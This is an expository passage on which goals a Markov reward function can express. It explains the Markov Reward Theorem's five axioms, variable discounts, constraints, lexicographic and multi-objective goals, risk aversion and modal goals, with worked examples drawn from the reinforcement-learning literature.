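The linear program tests one task at a time. Bowling and colleagues give a general rule made up of five axioms. A Markov reward function can express a preference exactly when the preference satisfies all five. Alice now ranks histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, rather than policies. She also ranks probability distributions over histories, such as a 90% chance of a clean kitchen and a 10% chance of a broken vase. She can do this before she knows anything about the environment, because the environment only limits which distributions an agent can bring about.

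### Four axioms about gambles

Four of the five axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proposed them in the 1940s as conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose Alice's robot can end its day with a clean kitchen, a clean hall or a broken vase, and she prefers them in that order.

- Completeness: for any two distributions, Alice prefers one or is indifferent. She must have a verdict on a clean kitchen with a broken vase against a dirty kitchen with an intact one, and "I can't compare them" is not a verdict.
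- Transitivity: since she prefers the kitchen to the hall and the hall to the broken vase, she prefers the kitchen to the broken vase.
- Independence: since she prefers the kitchen to the hall, she also prefers a coin toss between the kitchen and the broken vase to a coin toss between the hall and the broken vase.
- Continuity: some gamble between the kitchen and the broken vase is exactly as good to her as a clean hall for certain.

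Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that Alice always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. Once two of the utilities are set, her choices determine the rest. Suppose the clean kitchen has a utility of 1 and the broken vase 0. If she is indifferent between a clean hall and a gamble with a 90% chance of the kitchen and a 10% chance of the broken vase, the hall has a utility of 0.9. Because only the first two utilities are arbitrary, any other utility function for the same preference is this one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

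These axioms are already enough to turn a goal into a sum of rewards, provided that the rewards may depend on the whole history. Let u(h) be the utility of a history h, and let h·t be the same history with one more transition t, an observation and an action, at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

As in the driving test with the three-fault rule, the intermediate values cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty one. Subtracting the empty history's utility shifts every total by the same amount, so it doesn't change how histories compare.

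The XOR task, in which Alice wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state, shows that the rewards from this construction can depend on earlier actions. Suppose a two-step history has a utility of 1 if its actions differ and 0 if they match, and shorter histories have a utility of 0. The first step then earns 0, and the second earns 1 if its action differs from the first and 0 otherwise. Calculating the second reward requires remembering the first action. Other goals might require remembering everything since the start, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward.

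### Discounts that vary from step to step

Markov rewards suit only preferences that do not depend on the past. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) was the first of three papers to work out what this requires. It ranks "prospects", each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there. Pitis thought trajectories were poorly suited to ranking because if a robot risked entering a dangerous area but happened not to, its trajectory does not show how it would have behaved inside.

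Pitis assumes that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the time or on how the agent reached the starting state, and adds three axioms to the usual four. Under the first, the agent is indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour from its current state. Under the second, the utility of following one policy and then switching to another approaches the utility of never switching as the switch moves further into the future. Under the third and most important, dynamic consistency, the agent ranks its plans for the following steps the same way just before it takes an action and just after, when it does not yet know where the action has led.

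For a given state s and action a, let U(s, aΠ) be the utility of taking a and then following policy Π. Before acting, the agent ranks continuations by this number. After acting, it ranks them by the expected utility of following Π from the next state s′. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings identical, and two utility functions for the same preference can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Hence

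U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant R(s, a) is a Markov reward. The factor Γ(s, a) replaces the discount factor, but it may vary with the state and action.

Pitis gives an example that needs this freedom. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and doing so one step later is worth 60.

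With a fixed discount factor γ, the reward for each step must be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path to produce these numbers. The first reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so the middle path is worth more than the high path for every γ below 1, although the agent is supposed to prefer the high path. At γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path is worth −20 when it should be worth 0, and staying on the high path is worth −30 when it should be worth 50. Discounts that vary between 0.5 and 0.9 reproduce all the utilities.

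The fixed discount still gives the right optimal policy, which is to jump down as soon as possible. Pitis proves that this always holds, because for any γ below 1, exactly one Markov reward function reproduces the optimal utilities. But that function may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters if the agent never finds the optimal one.

Pitis also allows Γ to exceed 1 for some actions, so that a step makes the future count for more. Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 had derived the same kind of equation with a factor of at most 1, because they assumed that every conceivable trajectory has a bounded utility. Repeating a step with a larger factor would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis objects that some trajectories are impossible, and that a chess player need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. Suppose each attempt to continue along the high path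 fails half the time and drops the agent to the middle path. Even with a factor of 1.2, the plan of staying high for as long as possible has a finite utility, 182.5, because the agent is practically certain to slip eventually.

### From memorylessness to a plain sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach the same form with only one axiom beyond the original four. They rank distributions over finite trajectories. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires that Alice prefer A to B after some past exactly when she prefers A to B with no past at all. Let t·h be the history h with the transition t placed in front. The ranking of histories that begin with t is then the same as the ranking of what follows t, so

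u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

for some reward r(t) and some positive multiplier m(t).

This is not yet a sum of rewards, and the multipliers allow some strange preferences. Suppose a lavish breakfast is worth 1 but cuts the value of everything after it to a tenth, while a plain breakfast is worth 0 and leaves later value unchanged. Two possible lunches are worth 10 and 9. The lavish breakfast with the better lunch is worth 1 + 10/10 = 2, and the plain breakfast with the worse lunch is worth 9. The better breakfast and the better lunch together make a worse day, even though the preference is memoryless.

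Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such cases with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose Alice compares two gambles that contain the same past with the same probability but continue it differently. Additivity requires that her preference stay the same if we replace this past with another in both gambles, whatever the other branches contain.

It follows that every multiplier is 1. Alice is indifferent between a coin toss that gives a history h or the empty history and the same toss with its branches listed in the opposite order. By additivity, she is still indifferent after t is put in front of the first branch of each toss. One toss then gives t·h or the empty history, and the other gives t or h. Equating their utilities gives r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 unless u(h) is zero for every h that can follow t, in which case the multiplier makes no difference.

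A constant discount factor γ fits into this plain sum if we treat it as the probability that the run continues after each step. A run that continues with probability 0.9 after each step has the same expected total reward as an endless run discounted with γ = 0.9.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom concerns how strongly Alice prefers one history to another. She can express this without assigning numbers to the histories. If she prefers A to B exactly as much as C to D, she is indifferent between a coin toss that gives A or D and one that gives B or C. With unequal probabilities, she can express that one preference is half as strong as another.

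The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, assigns each transition t a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. For all distributions A and B, Alice must be indifferent between two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

The gambles have equal expected utility. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

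u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Putting t in front of both options multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), whatever the options are. The difference shrinks if γ(t) is less than 1 and stays the same if γ(t) is 1.

The cleaning robot from earlier loses 1 for leaving the dock and gains 4 for a step of cleaning, with a discount factor of one half. Let t be leaving the dock, A a step of cleaning and B the empty history. The first gamble gives a two-thirds chance of leaving and then cleaning, worth −1 + 4/2 = 1, and a one-third chance of doing nothing, worth 0. The second gives a two-thirds chance of leaving and then stopping, worth −1, and a one-third chance of a step of cleaning, worth 4. Both gambles have an expected utility of 2/3.

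To obtain the rewards, set the utility of the empty history to 0 and call the utility of the single transition t its reward, r(t). With A as any history h and B as the empty history, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A) repeatedly to a history t₁, t₂, t₃ gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, every preference given by such a sum satisfies the axiom, because u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). This is the Markov Reward Theorem (Theorem 4.1): a preference satisfies the five axioms exactly when a Markov reward function and a transition-dependent discount represent it. The rewards are unique up to a positive factor.

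The paper's appendix also gives an algorithm for finding them. Alice compares gambles to find the utility of each transition t and of t twice in a row. The first utility is the reward, and since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For a step of cleaning, this is 6/4 − 1 = 1/2. (The formula fails if u(t) is zero, but Alice can then put t in front of some other history instead.)

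### What goes wrong in the two counterexamples

In the XOR task, let A be "a₂ on the right" and B "a₁ on the right". After a₁ on the left, Alice prefers A. After a₂ on the left, she prefers B. If her preference satisfied the fifth axiom, then

γ(a₁ on the left) · (u(A) − u(B)) > 0

γ(a₂ on the left) · (u(A) − u(B)) < 0

The difference u(A) − u(B) is the same in both lines, so the two discounts would need opposite signs. The axiom excludes a negative discount, which would mean that after a certain action Alice wants the opposite of everything she wanted before. Bowling and colleagues explain the violation with only one of the two first steps, a₁ on the left, but that step alone is compatible with the axiom, and the contradiction requires both.

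In the unreachable-state example, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Her ranking breaks none of the five axioms, but it violates an assumption that connects policies to histories. Bowling and colleagues count policy π₁ as at least as good as π₂ if, after some number of steps, Alice always finds the histories from π₁ at least as good as those from π₂. Two policies that never behave differently produce the same distribution of histories at every length, so they must tie under any preference over histories, with or without Markov rewards.

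### How the conditions are related

Bowling and colleagues connect their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to those of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) may be any non-negative number (Theorem 6.1), and additivity is equivalent to it with γ(t) equal to 1 for every transition (Theorem 6.2). The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also hold in each row of the table below.

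| Additional axiom | Utility of transition t followed by history h | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole history | None |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h) | Any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | From 0 to 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ | r(t) + γu(h) | The same for every transition |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | 1 |

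Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's path-obliviousness axiom applies to goals such as winning at chess or tennis, where only the final result matters, but not to gymnastics, where the whole performance counts.

Theorem 6.1 has a gap when γ(t) is 0. Nothing after such a transition matters, so Alice is indifferent between t·A and t·B even if she prefers A to B, which violates memorylessness. The proof avoids this by assuming γ(t) is positive. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) later changed the memorylessness axiom to allow for terminal events, after which Alice is indifferent between all continuations.

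The Markov Reward Theorem also defines reward more broadly than the earlier results of Abel and colleagues, who fix one discount factor as part of the environment. In Pitis's cliff example, the discounts vary but all lie between 0 and 1, so the resulting preference satisfies all five axioms, yet no Markov reward function with a fixed discount factor can express it.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on the past only through a summary updated at each step. These preferences have to be dynamically consistent only once the summary is taken into account.

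### Has the reward hypothesis been settled?

To know whether the reward hypothesis is true of all goals, we must still determine whether all goals satisfy the axioms and whether the theorem's interpretation of the hypothesis is correct.

The hypothesis refers to the sum of a single signal, but the theorem uses two numbers per transition, a reward and a discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude from their own results that cumulative reward may be insufficient for memoryless preferences and that the agent may need the multiplier as a second signal. When a designer sends the rewards, Bowling and colleagues keep to one signal by having the designer multiply each reward by all the previous discounts first. The reward the agent receives then depends on the past through the product of those discounts.

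Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a goal is a deterministic memoryless policy, the hypothesis is true, since rewards can always make such a policy optimal. If a goal is a set or ranking of policies, the XOR task is a counterexample for Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prefer to define goals by outcomes. They argue that if a goal were a way of behaving, achieving it would require little intelligence, because the agent would only have to carry out the policy that defines the goal.

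This argument is convincing for a goal like a clean floor, but less so for goals about character. An employer may want a guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. An honest guard and a corrupt guard who are never offered a bribe produce the same history, so a preference over histories cannot favour the honest one. As with the unreachable state, the problem disappears if there is any chance of an offer.

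Some philosophers and economists reject the completeness axiom. In their paper on the three dogmas, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. There may also be no common scale for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The economist Robert Aumann criticised the axiom in 1962 and developed a utility theory without it. Abel and colleagues conclude that designers should know which goals they exclude by using rewards, not that they should abandon rewards.

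In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept the Markov Reward Theorem but argue that completeness fails for living things. They argue that organisms in different ecological niches cannot be ranked against each other, and that survival is a threshold to meet, not a quantity to maximise. Neither point shows that a single organism's preferences are incomplete. We can rank a grasshopper's possible lives without comparing grasshoppers with grass. A survival threshold even gives a complete ranking of those lives, with utility 1 for lives that meet it and 0 for lives that don't.

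The French economist Maurice Allais published a more direct challenge to independence in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two decisions differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first decision and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect the choice. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained and risk-sensitive goals can also violate their axioms.

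They reply to evidence that people are irrational, such as the experiments of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. Someone who wants to save money but keeps spending it may still have a rational goal. This reply works for mistakes, but not for someone who studies Allais's two decisions side by side, sees the conflict with independence and stands by both choices, because the pattern is then part of what that person wants.

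Preferences about time raise the same difficulty. Bowling and colleagues describe a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, prefers $100 immediately to $110 a day later. If this person would also take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, adding a 100-day wait before both options reverses the preference. As in the XOR task, only a negative discount could produce that reversal. The person's underlying goal may still satisfy the axioms if they regard the later impatience as a weakness, but otherwise no Markov reward function expresses it.

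*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) builds on Pitis's equation but applies the standard axioms, including independence, only to randomness in the environment. This allows agents to value randomness in their own choices, which is impossible if independence applies to every gamble.

Even if a goal satisfies all five axioms, the theorem depends on the rule for turning rewards into a preference over policies. Abel and Ho call Bowling and colleagues' rule "just one choice" among several.

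That rule leaves some policies unranked, so Alice's preference over policies is incomplete even though her preference over histories is complete. Suppose there is no discounting, one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1, …, and another earns 0, 1, −1, 1, …. Their running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the lead changes at every step and neither policy stays ahead.

Whether a goal goes beyond Markov reward also depends on the definitions used. Abel and Ho list average reward per step as more expressive than Markov reward. Under Bowling and colleagues' definition, average reward is already a case of Markov reward without discounting, because a policy with a higher average has the higher total from some step onward.

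## Goals with several objectives, risk or options to keep open

The axioms determine which preferences a Markov reward function can express, but they are hard to check for a practical goal. Skalse and Abate therefore study three kinds of goals directly: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk and keeping options open. They fix the discount factor and require one Markov reward function to rank all memoryless policies, including randomized ones, exactly as the goal does. For most goals of each kind, no such function exists.

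### Combining several objectives

Suppose the cleaning robot has two objectives with separate rewards. It earns 1 charging point for each step it stays at the dock and 2 cleaning points for each step it stays on the floor. With a discount factor of one half, staying at the dock forever is worth 2 charging points and 0 cleaning points. Going to the floor and staying there is worth 0 charging points and 2 cleaning points, and shuttling between the two is worth 0 of each. On a graph of the two values, the policies that involve chance fill the triangle between these three points.

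Alice still needs a rule that turns the two values into one ranking. Skalse and Abate consider four such rules:

- Lexicographic: compare the charging values, and look at cleaning only to break ties.
- Worst case: compare the lower of each policy's two values.
- Threshold: count how many of the two values reach a required level.
- Constrained: rank policies by charging until it reaches a required level, and by cleaning once it does.

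Their Theorem 1 states that if any Markov reward function expresses such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards, with fixed weights, expresses it too. The ranking depends only on the separate values, so two policies that agree on all of them must tie. A change in the visitation vector that leaves every separate value the same must therefore leave the value under the Markov reward the same. All these values are linear functions of the visitation vector, and a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do is a weighted sum of them (plus a constant, which affects no comparison).

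None of the four rules behaves like a weighted sum on the robot's triangle. Under the worst-case rule, the dock policy and the floor policy both score 0. A third policy, which leaves the dock with probability 1/3 at each step and then stays on the floor, is worth 1 charging point and 1 cleaning point, so it scores 1. But its visitation vector lies halfway between those of the other two policies, so every Markov reward function gives it the average of their values.

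To match the lexicographic rule, a weighted sum would need a positive weight on cleaning to break ties. A robot that shuttles but occasionally lingers at the dock does no cleaning and charges only a little, yet the rule ranks it above one that cleans all the time. However small the weight on cleaning, if such a robot charges little enough, the weighted sum ranks it below the cleaner.

A weighted sum cannot represent either rule. The threshold rule makes all policies within a region of the triangle tie, but a linear function that is constant on a region is constant everywhere. The constrained rule makes policies with equal charging tie below the required level and policies with equal cleaning tie above it, so the lines of tied policies change direction at that level. Under a weighted sum, these lines are parallel across the whole triangle.

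The exceptions are cases where the rule doesn't combine the objectives. If charging always had the lower value, for example, the worst-case rule would be the same as ranking by charging alone.

Theorem 1 resembles a 1955 result in social choice theory by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every probability distribution over them. Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof because an environment may have infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the distributions over them.

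Under Skalse and Abate's definition of a worst-case goal, the agent does not need to remember how much of each reward it has collected, although they suggest that Markov rewards cannot express such goals because it may need to. The rule compares expected values, which depend only on visit counts, and Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that a memoryless policy can reproduce the visit counts of any policy with memory, as long as it can randomise. Memory matters if Alice cares about the lower total in each run, because a robot that has already charged a lot should then clean. Peng, Tian and Fain study goals of this kind, using a method in which the agent's choice depends on the time and the rewards collected so far.

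A learner can still pursue many of these goals. If the rule is a smooth function U of the separate values, Skalse and Abate propose changing the policy in the direction that increases U fastest. By the chain rule, this direction is a weighted sum of the directions that improve each objective. The weights change as the values change, so an objective with a low value can receive more weight. The worst-case rule isn't smooth, but it can be approximated by a "soft minimum", an average that gives low values exponentially more weight. With the sharpness parameter set to 2, the soft minimum of 1 and 3 is about 1.04.

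### Constraints

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show which axioms a constraint violates. An agent chooses L or R twice, and each of the four histories has a main reward and a secondary reward.

| History | Main reward | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|
| L, L | 1 | −1 |
| L, R | 0 | −1 |
| R, L | 1 | −1 |
| R, R | 0 | 1 |

Alice wants the highest expected main reward for which the expected secondary reward is at least 0. She prefers a coin toss between RL and RR to LL for certain, because the coin toss has an expected secondary reward of 0 and LL has −1. If each option is mixed equally with RR, the coin toss mixture has an expected main reward of 1/4 and an expected secondary reward of 1/2, while the LL mixture has 1/2 and 0. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with LL has the higher expected main reward, so Alice's preference reverses, which violates independence.

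Constraints can violate continuity too. Bowling and colleagues' example of this mistakenly treats RR as breaking the constraint, but the example works with LR in its place. Alice prefers the coin toss between RL and RR to a coin toss between LR and RR, which she prefers to LR for certain. Mixing even a small share of LR into the best option makes the expected secondary reward negative, which is unacceptable, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as the middle option.

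Szepesvári describes a constrained problem whose best policy has to randomise. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a main reward of 1 and a secondary reward of −1. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 of each reward. Only the first step counts, and the expected secondary reward must be at least 0.

Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. Always moving right gives an expected secondary reward of −1/2, which violates the constraint. Always staying satisfies the constraint, but the expected main reward is only 1/4. The best policy moves right with probability 1/3, which gives an expected main reward of 1/2 and an expected secondary reward of 0. If the probability of starting on the left is 3/5 instead, the best policy moves right with probability 2/3. The best policy on the left therefore depends on how likely the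 agent was to start on the right, even though the agent knows it started on the left.

Designers often try to turn a constraint into a penalty by adding the secondary reward, multiplied by a weight λ, to the main one. In this example, moving right then earns 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves right and violates the constraint. If λ is above 1, it always stays. If λ is exactly 1, all policies earn the same combined reward, so the agent has no reason to choose the best one. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins equally often on average, but the opponent could exploit any strategy other than playing each move with equal probability.

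A designer may want a deterministic policy, since it is difficult to justify a self-driving car's decision by a roll of dice. A linear program can find a randomised policy that satisfies the constraints, but finding a deterministic one is NP-hard, because constraints can encode the problem of finding a round trip through N towns that visits each town once. In this encoding, each town is a state, each road is an action, and each departure from the home town earns a reward of 1. A full round trip passes through home every N steps, so its value is 1/(1 − γᴺ). Two constraints, one requiring at least this value and the other at most this value, rule out every deterministic policy except the full round trips.

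Researchers use constraints in training despite these difficulties. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) trains language models to maximise one objective while keeping others above adjustable thresholds. Constrained goals belong to a broader class that Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. This class contains goals defined by a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, such as learning to imitate an expert. Zahavy and colleagues show that reward functions that don't change over time cannot express these goals.

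Constraints can express more sets of acceptable policies than a single reward can, as the XOR task showed, but not every set. Miura proves that reward functions with thresholds can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no unacceptable policy's visitation vector is a mixture of acceptable ones. Consistent tasks with deterministic policies always meet this condition, because a corner of the set of visitation vectors is never a mixture of other points. The condition can fail when policies involve chance. If Alice accepts the dock policy and the floor policy but rejects every robot that tosses coins to choose between them, no reward functions with thresholds can separate the policies she accepts from those she rejects, because a mixture of two policies that satisfy a threshold also satisfies it.

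### Absolute priorities and incomparable outcomes

Lexicographic goals break fewer axioms than constrained ones. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that expected utility can still represent preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but may violate continuity, if each utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to decisions over time.

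They also identify a condition under which two numbers are enough, the "Safety First" axiom. It concerns an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of a good outcome and the unsafe one is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome. Alice compares policies first by their probability of staying safe and, if these are equal, by their expected utility, with unsafe runs counted as 0. If an agent earns 5 now and has a 90% chance of staying safe afterwards, the reward adds 4.5 to that expected utility.

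In one illustration, an agent with four steps to act passes up a high reward because the route to it is riskier. From another state, where both routes are equally risky, it takes the one with the higher reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem has a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained problems may lack such a policy. They attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy and constrained goals don't. The theorem assumes that the agent discounts every number in the list, so as stated it does not cover the Safety First case, because the probability of safety in their own model is not discounted.

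Lexicographic priorities are difficult to use in practice because exact ties in safety are rare. If one route has a risk of one in a billion and another has two in a billion, a lexicographic agent takes the safer route however much reward it gives up. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such priorities suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

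Alice might instead give up completeness. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a human expert who compares two trajectories answer "incomparable" as well as "better", "worse" or "equal". They treat "incomparable" as evidence that the objectives conflict, as when one drive is faster and the other safer, and use it to infer a separate reward for each objective. This makes learning harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model of the expert's answers has a convex loss function, so an algorithm that fits the model may get stuck at a suboptimal solution. The learner also no longer has a single best policy, only a set of policies that trade off the objectives differently.

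### Objectives with different discounts

Theorem 1 assumes that all objectives share a discount factor. If they don't, a Markov reward may be unable to express even a plain sum of them. Suppose an agent values both play and work, with a discount factor of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing now is worth 3 and working now is worth 2, so the agent prefers to play now. Discounted by one step, playing is worth 1.5 and working 1.8, so the agent plans to work at the next step. When that step comes, the values are 3 and 2 again and the agent plays, so if the choice keeps recurring, it will always plan to work next time and never do so.

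Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022), in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, link this pattern to human procrastination. They show that three requirements conflict: the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, indifference between options that are equally good on every objective, and dynamic consistency between plans made just before and just after an action. Pitis (2023) develops the result in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

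The conflict follows from a short calculation. By Harsanyi's argument, the agent must rank continuations by a weighted sum of their values for play and work, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Before taking a step that leads to one of these continuations, it ranks them by

0.5 · w₁V₁ + 0.9 · w₂V₂

because each objective discounts its own future. Dynamic consistency requires the two sums to rank all continuations alike, which is possible only if their weights are in the same proportion. Since 0.5 and 0.9 differ, one of the objectives must have a weight of zero.

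Each objective is consistent by itself, so the inconsistency comes from adding them. The agent can avoid it by remembering how much each objective's weight has shrunk since it made the plan, but its rewards then depend on more than the current state and action.

Different discount factors also make it harder to check whether any policy can satisfy a set of constraints. In 2000 the mathematician Eugene Feinberg proved that this problem can be NP-hard when each constraint has its own discount factor, even if policies may randomise.

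### Avoiding risk

Most people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this caution with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

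When the discount factor is at least one half, a designer cannot make an agent cautious in the same way by replacing its reward function with one whose return is a concave function of the original return. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that, for such discount factors, if two Markov reward functions rank all infinite trajectories alike, one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Markov reward functions therefore cannot express the usual concave utilities, which are exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions.

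Taking the square root of each reward does not work either. Suppose γ is one half and the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 4. A trajectory that earns 1 at every step has a return of 2, and so does one that earns 4 at the second step and 0 at all others. With the square-rooted rewards, their returns are 2 and 1, so they no longer tie.

Such ties also provide a proof of the theorem. Take three actions with rewards x < z < y. A trajectory that uses only the actions worth x and y divides the total discount weight, 1/(1 − γ), between those two rewards. If γ is at least one half, every division is possible. When γ is exactly one half, this is true because every number between 0 and 1 has a binary expansion. Some such trajectory therefore ties with the one that earns z forever, and its division of the weight gives z's relative position between x and y. A second reward function that ranks all trajectories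 the same way as the first must preserve the tie, so it must put its middle reward at the same relative position. This fixes all the rewards except for their scale and an added constant.

The theorem is false without the condition on γ, though Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the condition is necessary. If γ is 0.1, all later steps together count for only about 0.11 times as much as the current one, so the first step at which two trajectories earn different rewards determines which is better. The rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 then rank all trajectories exactly as 0, 0.4 and 1 do, although neither set is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The condition matters little in practice because designers usually set γ to at least 0.9.

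The theorem also covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, most of which may be impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one path, the state identifies the whole path that led to it, so the designer can choose rewards that produce any transformation of the return. If the choice between 5 and the gamble is the agent's only decision, the environment is such a tree, and Alice can give rewards of √5, √11 and 0 for the final outcomes.

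The difficulty arises when the agent can reach the same choice with different amounts already collected. If it has nothing, the certain 5 has the higher expected square root. If it already has 20, the certain option is worth √25 = 5 and the gamble about 5.02, so it should gamble. Skalse and Abate add that the tree-shaped solution requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

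The exponential utility can also escape the theorem if the discount may vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Suppose there is no fixed discount and no reward is negative, and let G be the total reward and α the degree of caution. The utility u = 1 − exp(−αG) then satisfies

u(t·h) = (1 − exp(−αr(t))) + exp(−αr(t)) · u(h)

This is a Markov reward followed by a transition-dependent discount between 0 and 1. It works because, under this utility, the amount already collected does not affect which gambles the agent prefers.

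Bowling and colleagues give an example of a goal that penalizes variance. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximize the average total reward minus λ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 1/4. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is 0. The second policy is better if λ is above 2, but it requires remembering the first reward. Every Markov reward function has at least one memoryless optimal policy, so none can make the second policy the only optimal one.

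Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and say that adding information to the state can solve it. This works for the best policy but not for the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. If λ is 4, Alice gives a certain 0 a score of 0 and a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 a score of −0.5. If each option is mixed equally with a certain 1, the scores become −0.5 and 0, and her preference reverses. The example also casts doubt on the goal itself, because an agent that prefers nothing to a free chance of winning 1 is not usefully cautious.

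### Keeping options open

An instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, even if it never does it. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, the philosophical term for facts about possibility and necessity. They define a modal reward function as one that depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as the current state and action.

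Theorem 3 shows that an ordinary Markov reward function can express a modal goal in any one known environment, because the designer can work out the modal rewards and write them down. But no single Markov reward function expresses the goal in every environment, unless the goal does not really depend on what is possible.

Suppose Alice wants her robot to clean the floor but never to go anywhere it cannot return from. In one house, the robot can always return to its dock. In another, the dock is on a step that the robot can roll down but not climb. In the first house, going to the floor and staying there is better than never leaving the dock, but in the second it is worse. Yet each of these policies produces the same trajectory in both houses, so any Markov reward function, or even any score for the whole trajectory, gives it the same value in both.

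A designer could express a modal goal with a separate reward function for each environment, but would then have to list every state from which the agent can return. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents learn in environments that nobody has described in advance. They also expect modal goals to be more robust. If a simulation underestimates some danger, an agent trained to avoid states close to harm has a margin of safety that an agent trained only to avoid harm lacks.

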